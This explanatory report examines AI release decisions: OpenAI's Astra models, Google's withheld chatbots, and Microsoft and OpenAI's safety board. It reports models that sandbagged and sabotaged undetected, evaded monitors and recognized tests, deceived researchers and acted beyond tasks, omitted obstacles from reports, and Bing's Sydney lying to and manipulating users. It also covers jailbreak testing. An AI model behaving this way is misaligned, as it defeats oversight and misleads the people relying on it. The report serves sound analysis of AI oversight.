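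In tests with prompts designed to defeat its training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI needed the other layers to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. The framework has no minimum refusal rate, so someone had to judge whether the refusals and the other layers together were good enough.

OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting security systems nearby, to see whether they would attack those instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This was a large improvement, and the same kind of behavior had just caused an accident. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected,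 and it sometimes committed sabotage without being caught.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

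GPT-6 Astra was already on sale with a Critical rating, so a dangerous level of ability was evidently not enough to keep a model off the market. According to the Journal, GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behavior rather than its abilities. Under the framework, signs of deception count as evidence that a model is not adequately aligned, but there is no passing score.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that its tests can stop a model close to its planned release. This was probably easier than holding back GPT-6 Astra would have been, because OpenAI's customers had received GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. A distributor could have kept GPT-6.1 Astra only out of its own products.

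OpenAI did release the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card, the report OpenAI published with them. Both models received a Critical rating for cyberattacks and a High rating for biological and chemical dangers. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for speeding up AI research. For that last rating, the 2025 framework requires stronger security around the model but no special safeguards for its users.

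Outside tests supported the cyber rating. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had the models try to break into its hardest simulated company network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute was testing whether AI can mount novel attacks on a hardened network, so the results are evidence of what the models can do, not of how well OpenAI's safeguards prevent misuse.

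OpenAI justified the release by saying it had applied "our strongest safeguards yet". The card covers training to refuse harmful requests, tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat that training), real-time safeguards and security controls. It also describes stronger protection against distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. OpenAI had already announced in September that all models of Astra's class would run with the monitors that stop unauthorized actions. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the day after the card, groups the company's methods under alignment, isolated testing environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

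Some of these layers had become less reliable since GPT-6 Astra. The new models resisted jailbreaks less well in testing, so OpenAI adjusted which risky requests they refuse. The models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

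Both models scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores still mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognizes tests can make their results misleading. If a model behaves well mainly when it detects a test, passing is weaker evidence of how it will behave in a customer's software. His worry is hard to dismiss, since internal tests of behavior reportedly stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

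Outsiders may be able to help with this. The day before publishing the card, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four research organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site.

### The safety teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI has also closed two groups that worked on longer-term dangers. It created one of them, the superalignment team, in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

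OpenAI replied that it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to help the whole company reach its safety goals. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do, and said it was committed to doing it.

The AGI readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. It closed in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, who led that work, left to do independent policy research. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that the world wasn't ready either. OpenAI said it supported his decision, and moved the remaining staff to other teams.

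The Safety Advisory Group was separate from both teams, and the formal process for approving releases continued after they closed. Microsoft had similarly eliminated its ethics and society team in 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI. As OpenAI argued, moving specialists into other groups can put them closer to the models, and the company's later work on Astra shows that it continued alignment research. But researchers spread among other groups have to persuade managers who also have models to finish, while a separate team with its own leaders and a promised share of computing power can pursue a problem that no upcoming product needs solved.

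## Why incumbents held back chatbots that startups released

Google had working chatbots for nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but kept them from the public. Google built the models itself, so its own executives made the decisions that Microsoft left to OpenAI. Google's record is probably the best evidence of what an incumbent does when it alone decides whether to release a chatbot.

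### Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started the first of these chatbots as a side project. Google described it publicly in January 2020 under the name Meena. It had 2.6 billion weights, and Google had trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Paid testers chatted with it and judged whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. A reply such as "I don't know" can make sense without being specific. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) reported that Meena averaged 79 percent on the two measures, compared with 86 percent for people.

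The score did not measure harm. Adiwardana and Luong said Google was not releasing even a research demo because it still had to address safety and bias. The team had wanted at least a limited release, as OpenAI had done with its early model GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. A Google spokesman said the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had blocked wider releases for various reasons over the years.

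Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and most other language models. The team built a much larger chatbot called LaMDA, with up to 137 billion weights, and trained it on 1.56 trillion words. In May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed an audience two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane.

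In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) measured the kinds of problems that concerned the reviewers. They wrote safety objectives based on the AI Principles, covering problems such as harmful suggestions and unfair bias, and paid people to label replies that broke them. They used these labels to train LaMDA to detect and discard its own unsafe drafts. They also measured groundedness, the share of replies making factual claims that authoritative sources support. Increasing the model's size made it better at conversation, but size alone improved safety and groundedness much less. Further training and letting the model look things up improved both, but LaMDA still scored below people on both measures. The reviewers' worries therefore had some basis, though the results did not establish what level of safety was enough.

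De Freitas and Shazeer kept asking Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, build it into the company's voice assistant and offer a public demo. The assistant's team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not approve the demo. Pichai personally asked the pair to stay but did not promise to release their work. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI. Shazeer later said, "We'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup."

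Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer. He says the company dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy among his colleagues. Google later fired him and said his concerns lacked merit. In August, Google let people try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only through three demos that did not allow open-ended conversation.

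Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, about ten months after its founding. Comparing it with Google is close to a controlled comparison, since the same two researchers used similar technology at both companies and mainly changed employers. But Character.AI's chatbots play characters such as Socrates, and users who want a convincing character may forgive invented facts that would be unacceptable in an answer from Google.

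### The December 2022 staff meeting

At a meeting within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google employees asked executives whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had already had LaMDA for a while. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur, citing CNBC.

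Pichai and Dean argued that a bad chatbot could damage people's trust in Google's other products, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Someone who saw it produce hateful falsehoods might start to doubt Google's search results too, a risk startups didn't face because they had no search engine. After similar failures, Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 and Meta had taken down its science model, Galactica, only weeks before the meeting.

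Dean was also concerned about bias, toxicity and accuracy. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) quotes his example of a chatbot that, when unsure, might tell users that elephants lay the largest eggs. Pichai said Google had to be "bold and responsible" and promised more conversational AI in 2023.

These are the executives' own reasons, which makes them useful evidence, but the executives were talking to employees who feared that Google was falling behind. Caution was a more comfortable explanation to give them than fear of losing search revenue, so the executives' statements alone aren't enough to establish what motivated the company.

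### The dispute over GitHub Copilot

Microsoft executives from other divisions also feared for their company's reputation when they objected in 2021 to a coding assistant from GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code. The tool, GitHub Copilot, used an OpenAI model to suggest code as programmers typed, and it sometimes made errors. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, overruled the executives.

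Friedman had good reason to expect success. GitHub had first offered the tool to its own engineers, who gave it a net promoter score of about 72, according to a talk published by AI Engineer. (The score runs from −100 to 100 and measures how likely people are to recommend a product.) The speaker said early products typically score much lower. The release was also cautious in some respects. Copilot was still in beta in late 2021, the setting of *Copilot(s)*, a business-school case by Nagle, Greenstein and colleagues (2023) about how to introduce it to the public. People expect faults in a beta product, so errors are less embarrassing.

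If Copilot succeeded, Friedman's division would probably get much of the credit, while a scandal could also hurt other divisions' sales of Office and Azure. So an incumbent's caution depends partly on which of its executives gets to decide. If the heads of those other divisions had held a veto, Microsoft might have held Copilot back, as Google did with LaMDA.

### A simple model of the decision

On purely commercial grounds, a company should release a model if

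G > p × L

where G is the expected gain, p is the chance of a damaging failure, and L is what the failure would cost the company. The formula leaves out harm to everyone else, except where it comes back to the company as lost customers, lawsuits or fines.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a startup and an incumbent hold the same model. Each expects to gain $500 million from releasing it and faces a 10 percent chance of a scandal. A scandal would cost the startup all of its $20 million in existing revenue and the incumbent only 5 percent of its $200 billion.

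| | Startup | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $500 million | $500 million |
| Loss if there is a scandal | $20 million | $10 billion |
| Expected loss at a 10 percent chance | $2 million | $1 billion |
| Decision | Release | Hold back |
| Most it would pay to cut the chance to 1 percent | $1.8 million | $400 million |

The incumbent holds back even though a scandal would take a far smaller share of its revenue than of the startup's. It would release the model only if testing brought the chance of a scandal below 5 percent. The startup would release it even if a scandal were certain, because it stands to gain 25 times the most it could lose.

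The last row matters more for safety than the release decision does. The incumbent would pay over 200 times as much as the startup for the same improvement, because it would turn a release the incumbent has to refuse into one worth $400 million. This holds even if the incumbent's managers care no more about the public than the startup's do.

### How investing in a startup moves the loss

Suppose the incumbent instead invests $1 billion in the startup, in return for 30 percent of the gain, and the startup releases the model under its own name. The incumbent's expected gain falls to $150 million. But if a scandal would cost it only its investment, its expected loss falls much further, from $1 billion to $100 million. The incumbent now gains $50 million on average from a release that it would have refused to make itself, and it has handed the decision to a company with much less to lose.

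This depends on the public blaming the startup. If 10 percent of the reputational damage reached the incumbent, its expected loss would rise by another $100 million, and the investment would no longer be profitable. With these numbers, the incumbent would break even at 5 percent.

OpenAI stood to take most of the blame for ChatGPT's mistakes because Microsoft's name was not on the product. Bing's chatbot carried Microsoft's name, and Microsoft faced the criticism when the chatbot's conversations went wrong. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI therefore gave it some distance from OpenAI's own releases, but very little from failures in Microsoft's products.

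Microsoft may not have invested for this reason. In a 2019 email to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates, Kevin Scott wrote that he was "very worried" about Google's lead. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of machine learning scale". This fits other evidence that Microsoft wanted speed and talent, so the change in who bore the loss looks more like a side effect of the investment than its purpose.

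The formula also predicts that a lab will become more cautious about scandals as its own revenue grows. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is consistent with that, but by then OpenAI also had formal safety rules, which it lacked when it released ChatGPT.

### Search advertising, running costs and accuracy

Google may have been protecting its profits more than its reputation. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, most of it from search advertising. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to look at a page of links and ads. This would reduce G in the formula, perhaps below zero, in which case Google would hold back even a perfectly safe chatbot.

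Thibault Sottiaux, a former Google insider, supports this explanation. Quoted in *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！* (Jay, 2026), he says he worked on LMChat, an internal Google chatbot much like ChatGPT, a year before ChatGPT came out. He says Google was too nervous to release LMChat and barred DeepMind, its London-based AI lab, from launching products that might hurt Google's business. His account deserves some weight because he was on the team, but he now works for OpenAI and has an interest in making Google look timid.

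Microsoft's behavior also fits this explanation. It is a huge company with a reputation to protect, yet it added a chatbot to Bing within months of ChatGPT's release. It had far less search revenue to lose than Google. Fortune (2023) observed that Microsoft, as a seller of workplace software, had a clear use for OpenAI's tools, while the benefits for Google were less obvious.

Concern about reputation explains two cases better than the threat to advertising does. The threat to advertising doesn't easily explain why Google refused to give outside researchers access to its chatbot, since a few hundred researchers would hardly reduce the number of searches. It also cannot explain the objections to GitHub Copilot, which did not compete with a search engine.

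Running costs are a weaker explanation. In its basic form, LaMDA drafted 16 replies to each message and showed only the best. More than 500 million people used Google's voice assistant every month, so if each had asked LaMDA one question a day, it would have had to generate more than 8 billion drafts daily. The cost could plausibly have kept LaMDA out of the assistant, and even more so out of search, but it was a poor reason to refuse a small demo, which Google could easily have afforded. OpenAI had much less money and still paid to run ChatGPT.

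Dean has continued to emphasize accuracy. In Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026), he says that the internal chatbot didn't always get things right by the standards of search, and that it had some safety issues. The LaMDA results support him on both points. But accuracy is hard to separate from reputation. The standards of search were high because people trusted Google's answers, so the same mistake could harm Google more than a startup. Google later released a chatbot that still made things up, so accuracy cannot have been an absolute requirement.

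Concerns about reputation and search revenue together explain most of what Google did, though the evidence does not show exactly how much each contributed. The difference matters for safety because a company will spend money to make a chatbot safer if it is worried about its reputation, but has no reason to if it is worried about advertising revenue, since a better chatbot would only take away more searches.

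### Embarrassment and catastrophe

A company that fears for its reputation looks hardest for failures that users will notice, share and blame on it. Many of these failures do real harm, such as when a chatbot encourages someone to hurt themselves, and Google's safety objectives for LaMDA covered harmful suggestions as well as offensive ones. But fear for its reputation gives a company less reason to look for misuse that users would hide, such as getting help with a biological weapon.

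By the same formula, even an incumbent may release a model it should hold back, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a release has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs the public $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the company's expected gain of $500 million. But an incumbent worth $1 trillion has an expected loss of at most $100 million, so it releases the model. A startup worth $1 billion has an expected loss of at most $100,000, so it has much less reason than the incumbent to reduce the danger.

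A company that withholds a model to avoid embarrassment can still unintentionally reduce catastrophic risk, because the public cannot misuse a model it cannot reach. But Google withheld its products much more than its research. It published papers on the transformer, Meena and LaMDA, and OpenAI built ChatGPT partly on Google's advances. Worrying about public reaction to a product also does little to prevent accidents inside a lab, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

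Worse, a company that fears bad publicity may not welcome research into its own technology. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and then complaining about it to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. Whoever was right, a paper like hers could embarrass Google even if it helped people assess those risks.

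Meena and LaMDA were almost certainly too weak to cause a catastrophe, so Google's refusal to release them can't show whether fear for its reputation would have kept it from releasing a model that could.

### How quickly Google changed course

ChatGPT's success reportedly set off a "code red" at Google (Fortune, 2023). Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor, according to Quartz's summary of a Wired investigation. Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge, described the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast."

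Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023, about two months after Dean had defended moving conservatively and the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. Google told reporters that it often reconsiders its conditions for releasing products, and that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

Google's promotional video for Bard showed it making a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell sharply. Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, describes a staff meeting in early March at which one employee called the launch "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed, pointing out that Google had worked on AI for a long time. When asked about the video, Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, said that Bard had not launched yet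 and was only a test. He also insisted that "Bard is not search", but admitted that Google could not stop people from using it that way. Google opened Bard to the public on March 21, 111 days after ChatGPT's release.

The formula can account for this if it includes what the incumbent loses by waiting. Before ChatGPT, Google lost little by waiting, because no rival offered the public anything comparable. Afterwards, it might lose users to OpenAI and Microsoft every month it waited. If waiting costs the incumbent in the example $600 million, releasing the model is now worth $1.1 billion to it, against an expected loss of $1 billion, so it releases the model even though the model is no safer than before.

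ChatGPT might also have made failures less damaging for companies by getting people used to chatbots that make mistakes. The fall in Alphabet's shares suggests that a failure could still do a lot of harm, though investors may have been reacting less to one wrong fact than to the impression that Google was behind.

Google had refused to release an open-ended chatbot despite pressure from its own researchers and the departure of two of its most valuable ones, but it gave in after only about ten weeks of competition from a popular rival. It was much slower to give up its caution about how to release one. It called Bard an experiment, gave it to testers first and kept it separate from search.

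This also limits what the world could have gained if Microsoft had built its own models. Microsoft might have held back its first chatbot out of the same fear for its reputation, but probably only until a startup released one. Google held back its own until OpenAI, which Microsoft had helped fund, released one.

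## The joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board

Microsoft had some say in the release of OpenAI's models through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body that the two companies set up in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, to review frontier models before release. The DSB is easy to confuse with OpenAI's nonprofit board of directors. Some of the trouble arose because those directors depended on Sam Altman, the chief executive, to tell them what the DSB had decided.

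### How the review was meant to work

The fullest public description of the board comes from the statement Microsoft prepared for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", meaning use in a product built on the model. Covering downstream deployment was important because Microsoft sometimes used a model in a product before OpenAI had released it.

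Teams from the companies prepared detailed documents for each review, drawing on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of building models. They recorded the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Where appropriate, they included adversarial tests and evaluations by outsiders. The review also covered what Microsoft calls "capability discovery", the search for unplanned abilities in a new model. Microsoft then reviewed its own product separately.

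When GPT-4 was ready in 2022, the DSB was probably the most important formal check on the model itself. Microsoft's Standard did not require anyone to measure a model's most dangerous abilities, and OpenAI did not publish its Preparedness Framework until late 2023.

The safety board's check was not necessarily reliable. Helen Toner, one of OpenAI's directors at the time, said in a deposition that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She also said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the court case in which lawyers played a recording of the deposition.

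Neither company has published the DSB's membership, voting rules or thresholds. It is also unknown whether either company could veto a release. Suppose OpenAI wanted to delay a model and Microsoft wanted to launch it. If each had a veto, the model would wait. If the DSB could only give advice, Microsoft could launch anyway. If the board had equal numbers from each company and needed a majority to stop a release, a tie would let the model through. Depending on the rules, either the more cautious company's judgment or the less cautious one's could prevail.

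Microsoft said that the DSB had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, but it did not say when. The date matters because GPT-4 reached the public in stages, first through a Bing test in India in 2022, then through the new Bing in February 2023, and then under its own name from OpenAI in March 2023.

### The lawsuit behind much of the evidence

Many details about these reviews became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competing AI company, sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. He accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, former employees and directors testified about how OpenAI had handled safety reviews.

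Jurors rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, and no court has found that Altman or Microsoft evaded a review. The witnesses testified under oath and risked prosecution if they lied, which gives their statements more weight than an anonymous quotation, but an honest witness can still repeat something a colleague got wrong. Altman defended his honesty in general terms. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) quotes him as telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

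### The test in India

In November 2022, Microsoft was testing a Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, with the public in India. Users had already complained about problems like those that later made the chatbot famous, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India 4 months ago, and no one noticed*.

Journalists found the complaints in February 2023, after Bing's chatbot began misbehaving in front of a much larger audience. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". That may well be true, but it does not show which model people in India were using two years later. A reader could easily have concluded that the complaints concerned old technology.

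Safety decisions did not move to the labs, or at least not only to them. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the New York Times that the company's tests in India had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in Bing there, according to Madhyamam Online's summary of a New Yorker investigation. The Indian users did not know they were trying OpenAI's unreleased model.

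The DSB had not approved the test. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before the DSB had evaluated it (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had found the same thing for her 2025 book about Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. This is the best-supported of the alleged bypasses because it rests on sworn testimony, independent reporting and Microsoft's confirmation, against its own interest, that it had used the model.

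OpenAI's part in the test is less certain. Madhyamam Online reports that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, which also summarizes Hagey's reporting, puts more of the blame on Altman and says he "allowed" Microsoft to run it. Both accounts could be true if people at OpenAI objected but Altman did not press the matter. Madhyamam Online also reports that OpenAI's leadership was not told at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI advising against the test unless the objection came from people below the leadership.

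Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the affair was "kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft bypassed the DSB here. The worst the evidence supports against OpenAI is that it failed to insist on the review and that Altman kept the failure from his directors.

A small public trial can be a sensible safety measure, and Microsoft had used one to settle the argument over DALL-E 2's pictures of empty shelves. The trial in India could have worked as one too, since it drew complaints about the right problem roughly three months before the main launch. But GPT-4 was far more capable than an image generator, and the companies had created the DSB to look for unexpected abilities before the public got access. If OpenAI had worked without a large partner, people in India would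 probably not have been using GPT-4 four months before OpenAI was ready to release it.

### Bing's "Sydney"

Microsoft presented the new Bing on February 7, 2023, and opened it to a limited group of users. Its chatbot could search the web and answer questions in conversation, with links to its sources. It ran on a version of GPT-4. OpenAI had shared the model with Microsoft the previous summer but had not yet released it.

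Microsoft had used hidden instructions, filters and automated conversations to make GPT-4 safer. It had also done extensive red teaming of the model with OpenAI, followed by numerous rounds on Bing itself. Some testers attacked the chatbot, while others used it as an ordinary person might, looking for harm that could occur without anyone intending it.

OpenAI still thought it was too early to release the chatbot. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* summarizes a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of rushing out a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4, and had said it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. According to Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*, some Microsoft employees also wanted to wait and learn from how people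 were using ChatGPT. Others worried that ChatGPT would take attention away from Bing, and Microsoft went ahead with the release.

Within days, Bing's chatbot was insulting users, lying to them, sulking, trying to make them doubt their own memories and claiming to have identified its enemies, according to a Verge report republished by techyes. In the best-known conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it was in love with him and that he was not happily married. The Times put the story on its front page, and the two companies hurried to reassure the public, as Fortune (2023) describes.

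Microsoft's first fix was to limit conversations to five exchanges. This worked because a chatbot writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it has written something strange, it continues from that text too, and the next reply may be stranger still. Microsoft calls this "conversational drift". The limit left little room for drift but did not change the model's tendency to drift, and it made Bing less useful to people with long, ordinary questions.

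The more lasting fix took months. Testers from different regions and backgrounds kept attacking the chatbot, and Microsoft added their findings to the data it used to improve the system. It also developed new measurements for each kind of failure so engineers could check whether a change had helped. Eventually Microsoft could allow long conversations again.

The extensive testing caught some of this problem. OpenAI had predicted strange answers, and users in India had already encountered some. It missed the rest partly because the tests Microsoft describes were better suited to catching forbidden content, such as bomb-making instructions, than to catching a chatbot that gradually becomes infatuated with a journalist.

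The Decoder defends the launch by arguing that society can only get the benefits of large AI models if companies develop them in public. Kevin Scott made much the same argument about experimenting in public. The argument is reasonable when a company cannot learn about a problem any other way, but it is weaker here because Microsoft had already experimented in public, in India, and had apparently not fixed the problems that experiment revealed.

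Mowshowitz's more unusual objection is that conversations with Sydney may have permanently affected how future AI systems behave, because developers train later models on text from the internet. He makes this point about the Indian test, but it fits the February launch better, since that was when newspapers around the world printed what the chatbot had written. The effect is plausible but hard to measure, and if it is real, Microsoft could not undo it by repairing Bing.

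It is unclear whether Microsoft bypassed the DSB in February. If the DSB reviewed GPT-4 before the launch, its review did not prevent the failure. If it reviewed GPT-4 only afterwards, Microsoft broke the agreed procedure a second time. Microsoft demonstrably overrode a warning from OpenAI, which either could not block the launch through the DSB or chose not to.

Here the lab asked for more time and the large company refused, which is the reverse of the common picture of a cautious incumbent restraining a reckless startup. OpenAI did have a commercial reason to want a slower Bing, which competed with ChatGPT for users, and it later benefited from being seen as the careful partner. But its warning was specific and turned out to be correct.

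### What Altman told the directors about GPT-4

OpenAI's directors could not test models themselves, so they relied on knowing that someone competent had done it. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one.

This account comes from Hagey's reporting, which draws on insiders. The alleged fault was that the directors believed a check had taken place when it had not. They had little reason to object to a risky feature, or ask for a delay, if they thought specialists from two companies had already examined it. The account does not establish that OpenAI released the other two enhancements without approval, so possibly no one bypassed a review.

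Altman might have misremembered, or counted approvals he expected to receive soon. But in a 2024 interview quoted by Fortune (2024), Toner said Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", and that after years of this the directors who fired him could no longer believe what he told them.

Toner repeated the broader complaint under oath in 2026, testifying that she was used to the directors not being informed about things, including the launch of ChatGPT, according to the Daily Journal. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust Altman, and that he resisted oversight, Piedmont Exedra reports. Both women voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and have a reason to defend that decision. Toner's claim about the three enhancements is unusually easy to check, though, because the DSB's records should show what it had approved.

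Altman is the one accused in this episode, and no one has suggested that Microsoft misled anyone. Microsoft's representatives on the DSB presumably knew which enhancements they had approved, but the directors seem to have learned of the DSB's decisions through Altman. A short written notice from the DSB to the directors after each decision would have exposed any mistake immediately.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

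The last dispute is over whether a new model needed DSB review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's legal department had decided it did not. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that the court played her recorded deposition on May 6, 2026.

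The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI introduced in November 2023. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was on its board at the time, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman shortly before they fired him. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive whose legal advice was in question.

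Sutskever's memo mostly repeats Murati's account, so it adds little independent evidence. He testified that all the screenshots in that section came from her and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, he said he didn't know. He also realized in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

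Hagey's reporting provides somewhat more support, because in it OpenAI's top lawyer denies saying what Altman attributed to him. But Mowshowitz presumes that Murati was a major source for Hagey too.

Murati is harder to dismiss than Musk or the directors. She now runs an AI startup that competes with OpenAI, but in 2023 she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify firing him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026). She feared that the company would fall apart without him. She therefore had little reason at that point to falsely accuse him of lying, although she might have misunderstood what he said.

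Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati and contended at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Because his opinion rests on that assumption, it is not evidence for the allegation.

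It is unclear whether the DSB eventually reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Murati's reported testimony covers what Altman told her but not what happened to the model afterwards, and Sutskever did not know. Mowshowitz, summarizing Hagey, refers to a "decision not to go through the safety board", which suggests OpenAI skipped the review, but he gives no further details. Even if Altman misstated the lawyers' opinion, the board may still have reviewed the model.

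Mowshowitz does not think such a decision was crazy, and objects mainly to the alleged lie. This view has some merit, because GPT-4 Turbo was a new version of a model that the DSB had already dealt with, and a model with no new dangerous abilities might not have reached any further threshold. But the review was supposed to find out whether the model had such abilities. A legal department is better able to judge whether a contract requires a review than whether a model is dangerous enough to need one.

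The alleged attempt to bypass the DSB in this case came from OpenAI, and it would also have denied Microsoft the chance to examine the model. Microsoft's lawyers spent much of the trial distancing their client from such episodes. Lopatto joked that they rose to question witnesses only to establish that Microsoft had not been there. They could fairly say that about a conversation between Altman and Murati, but it was less convincing about the DSB generally, since Microsoft had helped set up the board and had ignored it in India.

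### What the board could enforce

The DSB had little physical control over the models it reviewed. OpenAI trained them on Microsoft's computers, and either company could release GPT-4 to the public alone, although on paper both had to agree. A review therefore took place only if both companies followed the procedure or someone with enough authority insisted on it. In India, whoever objected at OpenAI could not stop Microsoft.

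According to Thurrott, The Wall Street Journal described Microsoft as having "influence without control" over OpenAI, because it had invested billions in a company that remained free to work with others. OpenAI was in a similar position with Bing, since it could tell Microsoft that the chatbot was not ready, but Microsoft owned the product.

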